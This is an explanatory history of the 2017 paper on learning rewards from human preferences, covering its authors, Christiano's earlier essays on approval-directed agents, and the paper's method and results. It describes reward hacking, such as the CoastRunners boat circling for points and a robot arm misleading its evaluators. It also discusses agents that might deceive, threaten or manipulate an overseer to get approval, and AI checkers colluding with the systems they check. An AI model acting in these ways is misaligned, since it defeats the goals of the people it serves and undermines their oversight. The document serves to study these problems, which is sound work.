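# Why "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) was written, and by whom

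## Goals that are hard to write by hand, and the two teams that took up the problem

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" is a machine learning paper published in June 2017 by six researchers from OpenAI, then a young nonprofit in San Francisco, and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. It describes a way to train a software agent without writing down its goal in advance. A person watches pairs of short video clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better clip in each pair, and the agent learns from those choices what to aim for. The method belongs to a family now called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which companies use to train chatbots.

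Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error. At each step *t* the agent receives an observation *o*ₜ, such as the picture on a game screen or the joint angles of a robot, and responds with an action *a*ₜ. In the standard set-up it then receives a number, the reward *r*ₜ. It learns to act so as to make the total reward as large as possible, with later rewards usually counting for a little less than earlier ones:

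*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, where γ is slightly below 1.

The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers. An agent that starts out pressing buttons at random gradually shifts towards whatever behavior the reward function scores highly, because it has no other definition of the task.

For some tasks this is easy. Play in chess or Go is intricate, but a short script can check who has won, even over millions of games. Atari games come with a score. The successes that made RL famous in the years before 2017 were in domains like these. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the contrasting example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be some function of the robot's sensor data, and it is not clear which function. If the robot earns reward whenever its camera detects no crumbs,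 it can sweep the crumbs onto the floor or point the camera at the wall. It is hard even to begin writing a reward for the egg, because a cook can see when the egg is done but could hardly express that judgement as a formula over pixels.

Dario Amodei, one of the paper's six authors, explained the difficulty in terms of information in an interview with Robert Wiblin, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017). Holding a good conversation is a very complex goal. A programmer who tries to write all of it down will take a very long time and probably make a mistake, but a short formula will leave most of the goal out.

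### The CoastRunners boat

In December 2016, Amodei and Jack Clark described an example in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild*. CoastRunners is a computer game about a boat race, and most players take the aim to be finishing quickly, ahead of the other boats. However, the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games and used the score as the reward, assuming that a boat with a high score would race well.

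The trained agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets and circled there, timing each lap to knock the targets over just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It scored 20 percent higher on average than human players, and higher than a boat can score by completing the course normally.

The learning algorithm was working normally, and Amodei told Wiblin that circling was in one sense "the correct solution". The error was in substituting "collect points" for "win the race". OpenAI had used the game's own score, which its designers made for human players who already know that the point of a race is to finish it.

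DeepMind (2020) later gave a more technical diagnosis. The points for targets act as a shaping reward, a series of small rewards on the way to the real objective. Shaping rewards can change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based", which roughly means that the agent gains credit for reaching a better position and loses the same credit for going back, so a closed loop adds nothing to its total. In CoastRunners, the boat gained points on every loop of the lagoon. The diagnosis makes the problem look easy to fix, but someone first had to watch the boat to discover it. Amodei concluded that a small change in the reward can produce a large change in behaviour, and that a person reading the reward function may have no idea which behaviour it will produce.

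Clark and Amodei suggested three remedies: letting the agent learn from human demonstrations, having people evaluate its behaviour, and training it on many similar games so that it could infer the usual goal of a race. They wrote that a very small amount of feedback from people might have stopped the boat from going round in circles, but they had not tried it. Six months later, the paper on human preferences reported an experiment of this kind on other games.

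### What *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* asked for

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had already described this general failure as reward hacking, in which an agent finds an easy solution that formally maximises the objective but perverts the intent of the person who wrote it. The paper's six authors included Amodei, then at Google Brain, a research group within Google, and Paul Christiano, then at the University of California, Berkeley, who was later first author on the preferences paper.

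Their subject was accidents, meaning unintended harm from poorly designed machine learning systems. Amodei told Wiblin that he had found the existing writing on AI safety too abstract to act on, while many of his colleagues in machine learning thought the whole topic was about machines rising up against their makers. He wanted problems that researchers could run experiments on now and that would still matter for much more powerful systems.

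The paper sets out five problems, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot as the example. The robot may knock over a vase to clean faster (negative side effects), or disable its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking). It may have to act well on matters that people have time to check only occasionally (scalable oversight). While trying out ways to mop, it may put a wet mop into an electrical outlet (safe exploration), or it may carry habits from the office to a factory floor where they are dangerous (distributional shift). The list became a common reference point but has had critics. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) examines three of the five problems in real deployments to find what the original framework does not adequately cover.

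Of these problems, reward hacking and scalable oversight lead to the 2017 paper. Amodei and colleagues argued that wrong objectives have general causes and do not simply reflect incompetent designers. One cause is that a measure can stop tracking success once something optimises it hard. The amount of bleach a cleaning robot uses may be a fair sign of how much it cleans, but a robot rewarded for using bleach can pour it down the drain. They also cited an evolved circuit that was meant to keep time but became a radio, picking up the emissions of a nearby PC. And they warned that a *learned* reward function can also be hacked if it gives absurdly high values to some inputs. This warning applies directly to the method that Christiano and Amodei went on to build.

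The problem of scalable oversight arises when the designer has a good way to judge the agent, such as asking a user to spend a few hours examining its work, but can't use it often. The paper mainly proposes semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward only a small fraction of the time but is still judged on all of its performance. In the active version, the agent can ask to see the reward when that would be most useful. The first technique the paper lists is to train a model to predict the reward and use its predictions wherever the true reward is missing.

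They also proposed starting with a simple control task, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and showing the agent its reward on only a random tenth of the episodes to see whether it learned nearly as fast as usual. The next step was to repeat the test with Atari games. If the agent needed little enough data, a human could then supply the rewards directly, perhaps for robot locomotion. The 2017 paper's experiments resemble this plan, since they use Atari games and simulated robots, with a trained predictor in place of the missing reward. The 2016 text does not contain the idea of replacing numerical rewards with choices between two clips.

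### Behaviour that people can recognise but not perform

Clark and Amodei's first remedy was demonstration, which seems the more natural one. If a goal is hard to describe, a person can show the agent what to do. There are two standard ways to learn from demonstrations. In imitation learning, the agent copies the demonstrator's actions. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm works out a reward function that would explain the demonstrations, and an agent then trains on that function in the usual way. Either might well have fixed the boat's behavior, since the vast majority of people who play CoastRunners try to complete the course.

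Both need somebody who can do the task, though. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot with many degrees of freedom (independent ways to move) and a body quite unlike a human one. One of the simulated robots in their experiments, Hopper, is a single jointed leg. To demonstrate a backflip with it, a person would have to choose the right force at every joint from moment to moment, which hardly anyone could do. But almost anyone can watch two attempts and say which looks more like a backflip. Jan Leike, another of the six, said in an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, that ranking clips of backflips is a lot easier than doing one.

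So the authors' first requirement was that the method should work when people can recognise the behaviour they want but can't demonstrate it. This rules out demonstration as a general answer. An RL agent of the kind they had in mind also needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to score in full.

### The six authors

Leike had already worked on that expense. He completed a doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning in 2016 and was on DeepMind's technical safety team by 2017. In 2016, he and David Krueger, Owain Evans and John Salvatier wrote a workshop paper, posted online in 2020 as *Active Reinforcement Learning*, about an agent that chooses when to observe its reward because each observation has a cost. One of their examples is a clinical trial, where the reward is a patient's outcome and measuring it requires an expensive medical test. The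 2017 paper cites this work in its discussion of which clips to show to a person, and describes its own way of choosing them as crude by comparison.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, co-wrote the laboratory's 2015 paper in *Nature* on learning to play Atari games. He also wrote a paper with Tom Everitt, Victoria Krakovna and Laurent Orseau about agents whose reward signal is corrupted, whether by a bug in the program that computes it or by somebody deceiving the supervisor. Their first example is the CoastRunners boat. The third DeepMind author, Miljan Martic, is the least documented, and there is no record of Martic's particular part in the 2017 work. Martic later wrote *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) with Leike, Legg and others.

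On the OpenAI side, Christiano began working full-time in 2017. He had already written a series of essays on agents guided by human approval. Amodei, a physicist by training, helped lead a speech recognition project at Baidu, then went to Google, and joined OpenAI in the summer of 2016. He managed Christiano and, by Christiano's later account, advised on the project's design. TWIML AI's *AI Robustness and Safety with Dario Amodei* (2017) lists his title that November as Team Lead for Safety Research.

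The version of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that appeared online in June 2017 lists no employer for Tom Brown, only a private email address. The version in that year's NIPS proceedings lists Brown at Google Brain, with a note that Brown did the work while at OpenAI, so Google Brain had no part in the project.

Who did what is mostly not on record. Neither version of the paper has a statement of contributions in its main text or acknowledgements. Christiano and colleagues report that they gave the feedback for the backflip and the other new behaviours themselves. They also report that "an author", whom they do not name, judged the clips for two of the standard robot tasks because time was short.

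The safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind worked together but remained separate. OpenAI announced the result in *Learning from human preferences* (2017) as joint work with "DeepMind's safety team", and DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback* (2017), lists three authors under each organisation. In July 2017 Amodei told Wiblin that OpenAI had a staff of about 55, and that its safety team so far consisted of himself and Christiano, with a third person due in a few weeks. He evidently did not count Brown. Both laboratories concentrated on reinforcement learning and took the long-term prospect of general AI seriously, and Amodei described getting AI organisations to cooperate as a smaller part of his team's job. Leike told Wiblin and Harris that the collaboration had only just started, and wished that the two would work together more closely.

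Three of the six later went to Anthropic, a rival AI company. Amodei and Brown were among its seven founders in 2021, and Leike is its head of alignment, according to EA Crux Project's *Jan Leike*. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive as of late 2026. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center, and by April 2024 was head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, according to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024). Legg still speaks publicly as a co-founder of DeepMind. Martic's current job is unclear.

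## Christiano's earlier writing on agents guided by human approval

Christiano had been publishing essays on agents guided by human approval since 2014, three years before he started full-time at OpenAI. Most appeared on a blog about what he called AI control. In *Scalable AI control*, he defines this as the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, to the best of the systems' ability. Researchers now call that problem alignment and mostly use "AI control" for safeguards meant to work even when a system has bad aims.

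The simplest way to let a person control a learning agent is to give them a button that delivers reward. Christiano thought this would work for the systems of the time but would work less well as they improved. A learner that plans parties better than its user is rewarded for plans that look good to the user, which may not lead to good parties. It might also learn to get the button pressed by deceiving or threatening the user. Christiano wanted methods that would keep working, or work better, as learning algorithms became stronger, which he called scalable.

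### Hugh and Arthur

His first proposal, *Approval directed agents*, dates from 2014. It has a human overseer called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. An overseer is the person whose judgement guides the agent. At every step Arthur follows one rule:

take the action *a* with the highest expected rating(*a*),

where rating(*a*) is the score Hugh would give *a* if he considered it at length. Usually Hugh rates nothing, and Arthur acts on a prediction of what he would say. A goal-directed agent, by contrast, looks for the action that best brings about some outcome. In Christiano's scheme, thinking about outcomes is Hugh's job: he should give the higher rating to the action he expects to turn out better.

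Christiano admits that such an agent is not optimal. If Arthur plays chess, it makes the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even when a better move is available. An action has to look good to both of them, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of Arthur's decisions. Christiano responds that the imaginary Hugh is much more capable than the real one. The imaginary Hugh can spend hours on a decision that Arthur makes in a fraction of a second, with help from assistants and powerful computers. He can also judge small internal choices, such as which lines of play a chess program should explore, and billions of well-judged small choices could add up to a system much smarter than Hugh.

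In return, the designer has to fix very little in advance. Arthur handles an unforeseen situation by doing whatever Hugh would approve of, which can include repairing Arthur's own reasoning or accepting a better overseer. An agent with a wrong goal may never correct the mistake, since the goal gives it no reason to. Christiano also expected mistakes in the set-up to do less harm. He imagined a Hugh so apathetic that he barely looks at the actions he rates. The resulting agent would be lackadaisical and people would soon notice, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal would have a motive to hide the problem.

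The philosopher Nick Bostrom had used the term "indirect normativity" for describing what is good by saying how to find out. Applied to outcomes, this needs an overseer wise enough to evaluate the whole future of the universe. Hugh can instead start with a simple agent, Arthur, who then helps him oversee a more capable successor, so that overseer and agent improve together.

Christiano was arguing from a thought experiment, and his claim about mild failure depends on how Hugh gives his ratings. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so Arthur drives. To prevent this, Hugh has to mark down risky behaviour even when it turns out well, or punish a collapse far more heavily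 than undue caution. If a collapse scores 0 and a safe crossing 1, Arthur will wait only if waiting scores above 0.99 on average, and few human raters could make such fine distinctions reliably.

Christiano also considered how Arthur would find out what Hugh approves of. If the program understood English, a designer could put the question in words. Christiano was less comfortable with an agent that had only labelled examples to learn from. In that version, Arthur takes the action with the highest predicted approval at each step. Hugh may enter a value for any action at any time, and Arthur updates its model. A clever agent would eventually learn that "approval" means whatever Hugh types in later. Christiano argued that it would still not try to influence what Hugh types, because it maximises only the predicted approval of the present action. He contrasted it with AIXI, a theoretical model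 of an ideal reinforcement learner, which plans ahead to raise its future rewards. He thought the version with examples might turn out fine with enough caution, but did not want to use it where the stakes were high.

Christiano gave an example from his own programming, a function that used a mediocre rule of thumb to choose between two methods for the next step of an optimisation. He could instead have labelled some cases with the method he preferred and trained a model to predict his choice. The model could have prompted him for more labels when it needed them. The 2017 system treats pairs of clips in much the same way.

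### The sampled-review protocol

About a year later, in *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano made learning from examples central to his plan. He argued that people would have to become far wiser than anyone is now to judge a whole future, but that they need only the information the AI system has to judge an action. For example, if an agent must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond, the overseer needs to work out only which box is the better bet on the agent's evidence, not where the diamond is. People could carry out this kind of reflection with help from AI systems and use the results as training data. Christiano wrote that this turned the idea from "very speculative" into "something we could literally build today".

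To save human time, Christiano proposed in *Human in counterfactual loop* that the system consult a person with a small probability, say once in 100,000 decisions. In every case, it would act on its prediction of what the person would say if asked. One person could then oversee a warehouse of thousands of machines by carefully reviewing a few decisions a day. The probability cannot fall to zero, because the predictor needs data, and a weak predictor needs a lot of it.

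*Concrete approval-directed agents* turns this into a protocol with two learning algorithms, A and B, and a human operator:

1. A proposes an action. With a probability of 99 percent, the system simply carries it out.
2. In the remaining 1 percent of cases, B decides whether to challenge the proposal. If B does not, the action goes ahead and B gets a score of 0.
3. If B does, the system calls the operator.
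4. The operator may start any number of further approval-directed agents as assistants. They never skip step 2, so B has a chance to challenge everything they do.
5. The operator gives A a score of +1 or −1 for the proposal, and B a score of +1 or −1 for the challenge.
6. The system drops the proposal and asks A for a new one.

Both algorithms learn to choose each action as if it will be scored, so the rare reviews also influence the actions that nobody reviews. Christiano stressed that a programmer could implement this immediately, which was unusual for a proposal meant to scale to very capable systems, though he did not expect it to perform well.

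The protocol depends on AI systems being able to explain an action nearly as well as they can choose it, and on the operator being able to check the explanation with help from the assistants. Christiano called the first requirement a tall order. As an example, he said it is much easier to train a drone on how well it flies than to build one that can explain why a particular motor command was right.

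### Manipulation of the overseer

Christiano's *In defense of maximization* discusses a deeper problem that would remain even if an agent could predict approval perfectly. People want good consequences, and approval is only a proxy for them. Actions that people approve of usually have good consequences, but an agent that searches for the most approved action is likely to find exceptions. It may find a proposal that the overseer will misunderstand, or an argument that wins by exploiting human weaknesses. In an extreme case, merely viewing the proposal compromises the overseer's computer and gives the agent control of the approval signal.

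Christiano replied that Hugh approves actions rather than outcomes, which leaves much less room for tricks. During a review, the overseer can get help from AI systems about as capable as the one under review, for instance by moderating a debate between two agents with rival proposals. Before the review, slightly weaker systems can look for holes in the procedure, which matters most for attacks that would do permanent damage the first time. The agent's internal steps might also follow the overseer's approval. The agent would then never search for tricks, because the overseer would disapprove of the search.

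These replies vary in strength. The AI helpers are useful only if they are honest, and they learn from the same kind of approval as the agent they are checking. Christiano had already abandoned a similar safeguard, a less intelligent "watchdog" that screened the output of A and B, when he realised that A and B might implicitly communicate with it. The idea about internal steps was mostly a hope. He called its feasibility the biggest open question, and standard training methods adjust a network according to its outputs. He knew of no credible concrete scenario in which maximising approval would go badly wrong, but he conceded that the protocol might fail once AI systems became much more intelligent than their users. He reported that some safety researchers considered the problem a deal-breaker.

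### The cost of human judgement

The effort of consulting a human overseer was already a problem in 2015, although no agent could yet outwit one. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from advanced technology, recommended a $50,000 grant that it later recorded on the web page *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023). In the project summary, Christiano wrote that meaningful human control becomes "increasingly limiting and expensive" as AI grows more capable.

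*Efficient feedback* explains why scoring a system's behaviour takes more human work than the usual labelling of data. For image recognition, people can label a set of pictures once and researchers can train many models on it. Scores for behaviour are harder to reuse. In Christiano's example, people score a question-answering system's answers, the system changes, and its new answers need new scores. A fixed database of human answers would avoid this, but the system would then learn to answer only as a human would, and would get no credit for a good answer that differed from the one in the database.

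Christiano mainly suggested training an evaluator to predict the human ratings and training the question-answering system on the evaluator's predictions, both in parallel. He called this very straightforward in a sense, but suspected that making it work well would be "both challenging and informative". He also recommended saving human attention for the most informative cases. With a video game agent in place of the question-answering system, this proposal contains most of the 2017 design.

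Most of the rest is in *Optimizing with comparisons*. When Christiano imagined himself as the rater, he found it really hard to score a single action, because the right score depended on what else the agent could have done. Comparing two actions felt much easier. He therefore proposed a function *C*(*a*, *a*′), which is positive if *a* is better and negative if *a*′ is better. If people's choices reflect a hidden score *V*, then

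*C*(*a*, *a*′) = *V*(*a*) − *V*(*a*′),

and the agent can simply maximise *V*. But people may also prefer *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*, so that no action is best. Christiano's solution was to treat *C* as the payoff in a game between two players, where one player's gain is the other's loss. If training settles down, it settles on a mixture of actions that no alternative reliably beats. The 2017 paper uses the simpler assumption of a hidden score.

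Christiano considered the most important application to be learning to predict which of two outputs a human would prefer, then training an agent on the predictor. He expected this to work significantly better than predicting scores, especially early in training, when all the outputs would be bad.

Christiano later dated his first post on RLHF to 2015, which rules out the 2014 post about Hugh and Arthur. He most likely meant *Efficient feedback*. *Optimizing with comparisons* refers to an earlier discussion of training an agent on predicted human judgements, and *Efficient feedback* contains one. The list in *Paul Christiano's AI control blog* also fits, if it runs roughly in order of writing. *Efficient feedback* appears there a few places before *Abstract approval-direction*, which came about a year after the 2014 post.

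By 2016, Christiano had reframed the need for so much human feedback as a standard technical problem, which Amodei and colleagues called semi-supervised reinforcement learning. He wrote a post with that title.

Christiano's *Scalable AI control* (2017), a set of January slides with the same title as the blog post, shows where this fitted into his larger plan. For any AI system that works, he wanted an aligned version that was nearly as efficient, because otherwise developers would have an incentive to "skimp" on alignment. He named producing the reward function as the key challenge for reinforcement learning. The slides outline a scheme called ALBA, in which an expert trains a weak agent by demonstration or feedback. The expert and the agent then work together, spending more time to find better decisions. This partnership trains the next agent, and the cycle repeats. Christiano later developed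 the plan under the name iterated amplification.

The slides list semi-supervised learning among the problems still to solve. In *Highlights from Asilomar workshop on Beneficial AI*, Krakovna (2017) described Christiano's approach only as using semi-supervised learning to depend less on human feedback.

In March 2017 Christiano quantified the overhead he would accept from the scheme. The overhead is roughly the slowdown in training, plus the share of evaluations that go to the overseer multiplied by how many times more resources the overseer uses than the agent. He would be happy with 10% + 0.01% × 1000 = 20%, which allows one call to the overseer for every 10,000 calls to the agent. He also wrote that he had recently prioritized building a practical implementation over further conceptual work, because he now needed evidence about what works in practice. The paper on human preferences came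 out three months later.

### Approval-direction and the 2017 method compared

Arthur takes the action with the highest predicted rating at that moment, whereas the 2017 agent learns to maximise total reward over time, as in ordinary RL. Its rewards, however, come from a reward predictor, a neural network trained on the human choices between clips. The agent will accept a low predicted reward now for higher ones later, which is the kind of planning Christiano had wanted to keep out of Arthur.

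The backflip example suggests why he accepted this. A simulated leg has to crouch before it can flip. Arthur's overseer would have to recognise, before seeing the flip, that a certain force at a certain joint is a good start to it, much like the operator judging the drone's motor command. In the 2017 method, a person only has to choose the clip that looks more like a flip, and the learning algorithm discovers that crouching leads to one.

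But the agent can then find a sequence of steps that raises the predicted reward in ways nobody wanted. *MONA* (2025) treats the choice between the two designs as a matter of degree. Its agent maximises only the reward for the current step, but that reward includes an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects. The more of the agent's foresight comes from the overseer, the less room there is for reward hacking that takes several steps. Reward hacking within a single step is still possible but easier to deal with. Arthur is at one end of this range, because all its foresight comes from Hugh, and the 2017 agent is near the other end.

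The evidence that the essays led to the paper is good but indirect. The paper cites none of them. It credits its basic approach to work on learning from preferences that Riad Akrour and colleagues published from 2012 onwards, so someone who read only the paper would take it for a continuation of that research. The evidence for a link to the essays is the paper's close match with *Efficient feedback* and *Optimizing with comparisons*, Christiano's remark of March 2017, and his later account of the project, which starts from the 2015 post.

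The paper's method is closest to Christiano's essays in how it reduces the human's work. Both have a predictor stand in for the human, use comparisons instead of scores, and ask the human about only a tiny share of what the agent does. Unlike the essays, the paper includes no assistants or challenger to improve the overseer's judgement. The person comparing the clips also decides in seconds, whereas Christiano gave Hugh, the overseer in his essays, hours.

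## The 2017 paper as a test of whether human judgement is affordable

When Christiano started full-time at OpenAI in 2017, he considered using a program instead of human raters to compare the clips. The experiment would have shown that an agent could learn from a practical number of answers. Amodei convinced him that going straight to human feedback would be "more compelling", as Christiano recalled in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023).

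Before 2017, many of the people he hoped to persuade, including most machine learning researchers he talked to and many who worked on alignment, thought that training AI on expensive human evaluations was impractical. They therefore took little interest in its deeper difficulties. Testing with a simulated rater could have answered part of this objection by showing how few answers the agent needs, but not whether hired people, who make mistakes and disagree with each other, give answers good enough to learn from.

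In the paper's introduction, Christiano and colleagues also treated the problem as one of human time. They had ruled out hand-written rewards and demonstrations, which left feedback on the agent's own behaviour. A person could in principle act as the reward function, but scoring one of the paper's Atari runs would take 23 weeks at 40 hours a week, because a run lasts 50 million steps, or about 926 hours of play at 15 steps a second. They concluded that the amount of feedback had to fall by several orders of magnitude.

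The version of the paper posted online lists four requirements, which the shorter conference version leaves out. The method should:

1. work on tasks where people can recognise the right behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it;
2. let non-experts teach the agent;
3. scale to large problems;
4. need little feedback from the user.

### Earlier agents that learned from human judgements

Other researchers had already met most of these requirements on small problems. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) described TAMER, a system in which a trainer watches an agent and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The agent learns to predict these signals and takes whichever action it expects the trainer to approve of most. Five years later, Christiano gave much the same rule to Arthur, his approval-directed agent.

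Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines on average. Another nineteen people trained a simulated car to rock its way out of a valley. At least a quarter of the trainers on each task couldn't program, and on the car task the four without a computer science background did as well as the others or slightly better. TAMER agents learned faster than the best automatic methods for Tetris, which eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game but needed thousands of games to do it.

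In *APRIL* (2012), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag worked on swarms of robots, where a designer may know what the whole swarm should do without knowing what to reward in a single robot or how to demonstrate it. In their method, an expert ranks each new demonstration against the best one so far. A couple of dozen rankings were enough for competent behaviour on the car problem and on a simulated cancer treatment. With *Programming by Feedback* (2014), the group reduced this to a handful of interactions on some test problems and also programmed a small humanoid robot.

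Short clips also had a precedent. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli had an agent show an expert pairs of short runs for tasks that are hard to demonstrate. But their expert was a program that compared each run with a target behaviour they had designed by hand. Both runs in a pair started from the same state, which requires a simulator that can return to any chosen state.

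Christiano and colleagues acknowledge their debt to Akrour and say that their way of asking for feedback closely follows Wilson's. They claim scale as their new contribution. Akrour's group had worked on small discrete problems and on continuous ones with four degrees of freedom. The 2017 paper uses simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom, and Atari games that the agent sees only as images. Its human judges also compared short clips, whereas Akrour's expert judged whole runs. Christiano and colleagues estimate that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group, with less than ten times as much human time.

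So it was still an open question whether a method could meet the third and fourth requirements together. Two dozen rankings take little human time, but nobody had shown that feedback would still take little time for an agent that needs hundreds of hours of practice.

### How the system learns

The system has two neural networks. One is the agent's policy, which chooses its actions, and the other is the reward predictor. Three processes run at the same time:

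1. The agent acts in the game or simulator. A standard RL algorithm adjusts its policy to collect as much *predicted* reward as possible.
2. The system takes pairs of clips from this behaviour and shows them to a person, who answers "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell".
3. The reward predictor trains on the answers collected so far, and its updated predictions go back to the agent.

At first the clips showed an untrained agent acting at random. In the Atari experiments, people made 500 comparisons of such clips at the start. They then made comparisons less often as training went on, with about half as many in the same stretch of training once the agent had twice as much experience. To choose which clips to compare, the system trained three reward predictors on different samples of the comparisons already made. It drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and kept those for which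 their predictions differed most.

The researchers also had to keep information about the goal from leaking to the agent. They blacked out the score on the Atari screen and removed the signal that an attempt is over. With that signal, an agent whose attempts end whenever it falls can learn that falling matters.

The reward predictor gives a number to every step, but people judge only whole clips. To connect the two, the authors add up the predicted rewards in each clip. If the sums are *R*₁ and *R*₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

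*P* = exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂)).

Suppose the sums are 3 and 1. Then *P* = e³ / (e³ + e¹) ≈ 0.88. Sums of 13 and 11 would give the same probability, because only the difference matters. The Elo system in chess similarly turns the gap between two players' ratings into a probability that one beats the other.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" then assumes that a person answers at random 10 percent of the time, which changes the prediction to 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.84. The probability never rises above 0.95, however far apart the sums are. Without this limit, one careless click on an obvious pair could distort the predictor badly.

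Training compares these probabilities with the actual choices. The penalty for each answer is −log of the probability the predictor assigned to it. In the example, the penalty is about 0.17 if the person picks the first clip and 1.85 if they pick the second, so a surprising answer changes the predictor much more. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the system discards "can't tell" answers. People judge only whole clips, so the predictor has to learn which moments are good from many overlapping cases, such as clips with and without a ball getting past the opponent.

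The formula also models how people make mistakes, and other models are possible. In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour and colleagues assumed that users err only when two demonstrations are nearly equal in value. The fixed error rate in the 2017 paper seems better suited to contractors who answer every few seconds. Neither assumption describes a rater who is consistently wrong in one direction. *B-Pref* (2021), a later set of tests for such methods, uses the same basic formula and warns that a learner may infer preferences poorly if it doesn't account for how its teacher errs.

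### Comparisons instead of scores

The paper's main reason for using comparisons is that people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them, especially on the robot tasks. This matches Christiano's earlier impression. The paper reports it as the authors' experience and gives no measurements.

The researchers did measure whether comparisons are easier to *learn* from. In this test, a program either picked the better clip of each pair or gave the true total reward of each clip. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because reward sizes vary a lot there, which makes the exact totals hard to predict. On Atari, neither type of feedback was consistently better. The researchers had reduced the Atari rewards more or less to plus or minus, so this difficulty did not arise.

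The length of the clips was a compromise. A longer clip gives the predictor more information than a single frame, but less per frame. Very short clips waste the rater's time, because it takes a while to understand what is going on. The researchers tried to choose the shortest length at which response time depended on viewing time rather than on this initial confusion, which was between one and two seconds.

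### Results on robots and Atari games

The main experiments used tasks that already had a reward function, which the authors hid from the agent and used to measure its success. They compared training on human choices between clips, training on the choices of a program that always picked the clip with more true reward, and training on the true reward. Contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer a question, so each experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

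On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to come close to ordinary RL. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient. On one task, a four-legged robot called Ant, people did clearly better than the program. Their instructions were to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, which proved a useful intermediate goal. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less.

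The seven Atari games were harder. People made 5,500 comparisons per game, and their answers were usually about as useful as the program's or slightly worse. Often they worked about as well as 40 percent fewer answers from the program. Even with the program's perfect answers, the agents in Breakout and Space Invaders improved a great deal but never reached the level of ordinary RL.

In Qbert, where the player hops around a pyramid of blocks to change their colour, the agent trained by people never got past the first level. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" suggests that short clips of this game may be confusing. In the driving game Enduro, the agent trained by people did better than the one trained on the true score. An agent that drives at random hardly ever overtakes another car, so it rarely scores and has little to learn from. The contractors tended to reward any progress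 towards overtaking, which gave the agent more to learn from.

Each result with human feedback comes from a single run, whereas the other curves average three runs on Atari and five on the robots. A single run can mislead because deep RL is erratic. Leike told Wiblin and Harris that training the same agent from ten random starting points can give widely varying results, and the paper reports that learned rewards make training less stable. The successes on Ant and Enduro have plausible explanations, but a repeat might have come out differently. The broader finding, that human answers are nearly as useful as perfect ones, has better support because it holds across most of the fifteen tasks.

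The contractors were non-experts, as the second requirement specified, though one of the authors gave the feedback instead on two robot tasks. But the contractors had detailed instructions. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, they had to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and use its height to break ties. For Atari, they first had to play the game for five minutes. The experiments therefore tested whether people could convey a goal that somebody had already put into words.

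People can also judge only what they can see. The standard robot tasks penalise large forces at the joints, but the researchers removed this penalty because forces are invisible in a video. In a related experiment, a robot arm misled its evaluators by exploiting a similar limit.

### The backflip

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" describes the purpose of its method as solving tasks that have no reward function. Its best-known example is Hopper's backflip. One or more of the authors compared about 900 pairs of clips in less than an hour, while the agent accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. The agent learned to flip backwards, land upright and repeat the flip.

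OpenAI reported that its researchers had also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip. Their formula multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a factor that grows with the robot's height and depends on a few other quantities. It worked, but they judged the result "a lot less elegant" than the flip trained from human feedback. The paper says that it is unclear how to write a reward for behaviours like this one, and the formula weakens that statement somewhat, since it shows that a backflip can be specified by hand. Human feedback took half the time and required no knowledge of which variables in the simulator described rotation and height.

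The paper has two other examples of this kind. With 800 comparisons, a two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg. With about 1,300, an Enduro agent learned to stay level with the other cars instead of overtaking them, although changes in the background confused it. Enduro's own score rewards overtaking, so this example shows that giving different answers was enough to change the agent's goal.

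### Why feedback has to continue

Collecting all the comparisons at the beginning and then leaving the agent to train would be easier. When the researchers tried this on Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. It repeated the same pattern of returns in volleys that could go on forever.

The program gave the answers in this test, so human error was not to blame. The reward predictor learns to judge play from early clips, in which the agent is clumsy. As the agent improves, it reaches situations missing from those clips, where the predictions may be wrong. The agent then maximises the wrong predictions. Leike explained to Wiblin and Harris that neural networks are bad at recognising unfamiliar situations and "still give very confident answers". He thought a detector for such situations might be worth trying, but the team had not tried one.

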